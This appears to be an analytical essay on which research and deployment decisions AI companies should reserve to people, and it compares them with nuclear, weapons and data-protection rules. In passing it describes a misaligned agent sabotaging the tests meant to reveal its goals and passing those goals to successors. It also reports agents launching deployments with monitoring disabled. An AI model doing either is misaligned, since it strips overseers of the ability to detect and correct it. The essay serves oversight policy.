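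Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will hand its research to a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Such an agent could pass its goals on to its successor through training and sabotage the tests meant to reveal them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which standard tests couldn't distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company therefore can't rely on those tests to show that delegating is safe. They call the chance of such a handoff "significant" but don't estimate it, and the case isn't evidence that any company has put a misaligned model in charge of its research.

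### The decisions nobody has listed

AI companies have handed less of their decision-making to AI than of their other work. Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into setting the direction of research and authorising consequential steps, whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse. People still set the broader direction, though in one Anthropic project AI agents designed every experiment and setting the direction was the only meaningful role left to a human. Senior staff and safety committees still authorise the consequential steps.

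It is unclear which of these decisions the companies have promised to keep. In a filing with the American financial regulator in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. It hasn't said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest some candidates:

- approving a costly training run
- scaling up experiments
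- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of agents
- pausing development, or retiring a model

They want companies to disclose their own lists, and don't ask the government to impose this one. Each company would report which decisions it treats as non-delegable, how it makes sure that people form their own judgment about them, and every case in which an agent made one anyway. A company could comply with a very short list, but publication would at least let people compare companies and notice if one dropped an item. They also want outsiders to check what the companies report. Apollo has an interest in that recommendation, since it already tests monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't make the recommendation worse. The most extensive assessment so far, of Anthropic by the research organisation METR, had most of its decisive evidence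 redacted.

Speed is a much weaker reason to hand over these decisions than to hand over the research itself. Agents may choose thousands of experiments a week, and having a person approve each one would slow everything down. A company releases a major model only a few times a year. If it does so every two months and a committee takes three days to review each release, the reviews take up about 5% of the time, and the agents can carry on with other work during them. Saving those three days would hardly justify giving up the last human decision before a release.

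Pistillo and colleagues mention shutting down agents or training runs as a decision that companies might reserve to people, but they also worry about how long people take to stop a misbehaving agent. If only a person may shut it down, the agent keeps going until somebody has read the alert. It seems better to let either a person or an automated monitor stop a run and to require a person to restart it. An unnecessary stop wastes some computing time, which may be far less harmful than restarting a run that should have stayed off. This rule would need an exception for cases where stopping is itself dangerous, such as an agent halfway through repairing a hospital's network.

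Reserving a decision on paper also doesn't stop an agent from making it. OpenAI has reported that its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. That amounts to weakening oversight, which is on the list of candidate decisions to reserve to people. A shop can prevent its customers' agents from adding a payment method by giving them no way to do it, and AI companies will need something similar for any decision they seriously intend to keep for people.

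### The act, the review and the authorisation

| Rule | What people keep | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear policy | Authorising a launch, and critical steps in informing and carrying it out | None stated |
| Experts' text on autonomous weapons | Judgment and control of a kind that states dispute | Not binding |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals | Contract, law, explicit consent |
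| UK Act of 2025 | A review on request | Stricter rule for sensitive data |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to intervene; confirmation of biometric matches | Waiver for police and borders |
| AI companies | Authorising consequential steps, in current practice | Each company can change its practice |

Almost none of these rules require a person to perform the act itself. The closest is the treaty the ICRC wants, which would bar machines from selecting human targets. In the other cases, people let machines do the work and argue about human approval and review.

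Whether people keep a decision depends in large part on how often it comes up. A president may never face a nuclear launch, and an AI company authorises a few releases a year, so a person can give each decision proper thought. Lenders make far too many decisions for that, and European law often requires human review only when somebody complains. For target selection, the time available varies widely. People have days to consider a planned strike on a headquarters but may have only seconds to use a missile defence, so a single level of human control for all weapons would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

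The rules also differ in who can set them aside. A loan applicant can agree to an automated decision, and the decision is mostly about her. Nobody can consent for the people a weapon might kill, so an exception there needs another justification, such as the lives a missile defence saves. AI companies decide for themselves which decisions to reserve, even though they gain from delegating, and the people who would suffer from a bad release have no right to a review. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Legislators could also require those frameworks to list non-delegable decisions, so that a company could no longer hand one over without telling anyone.
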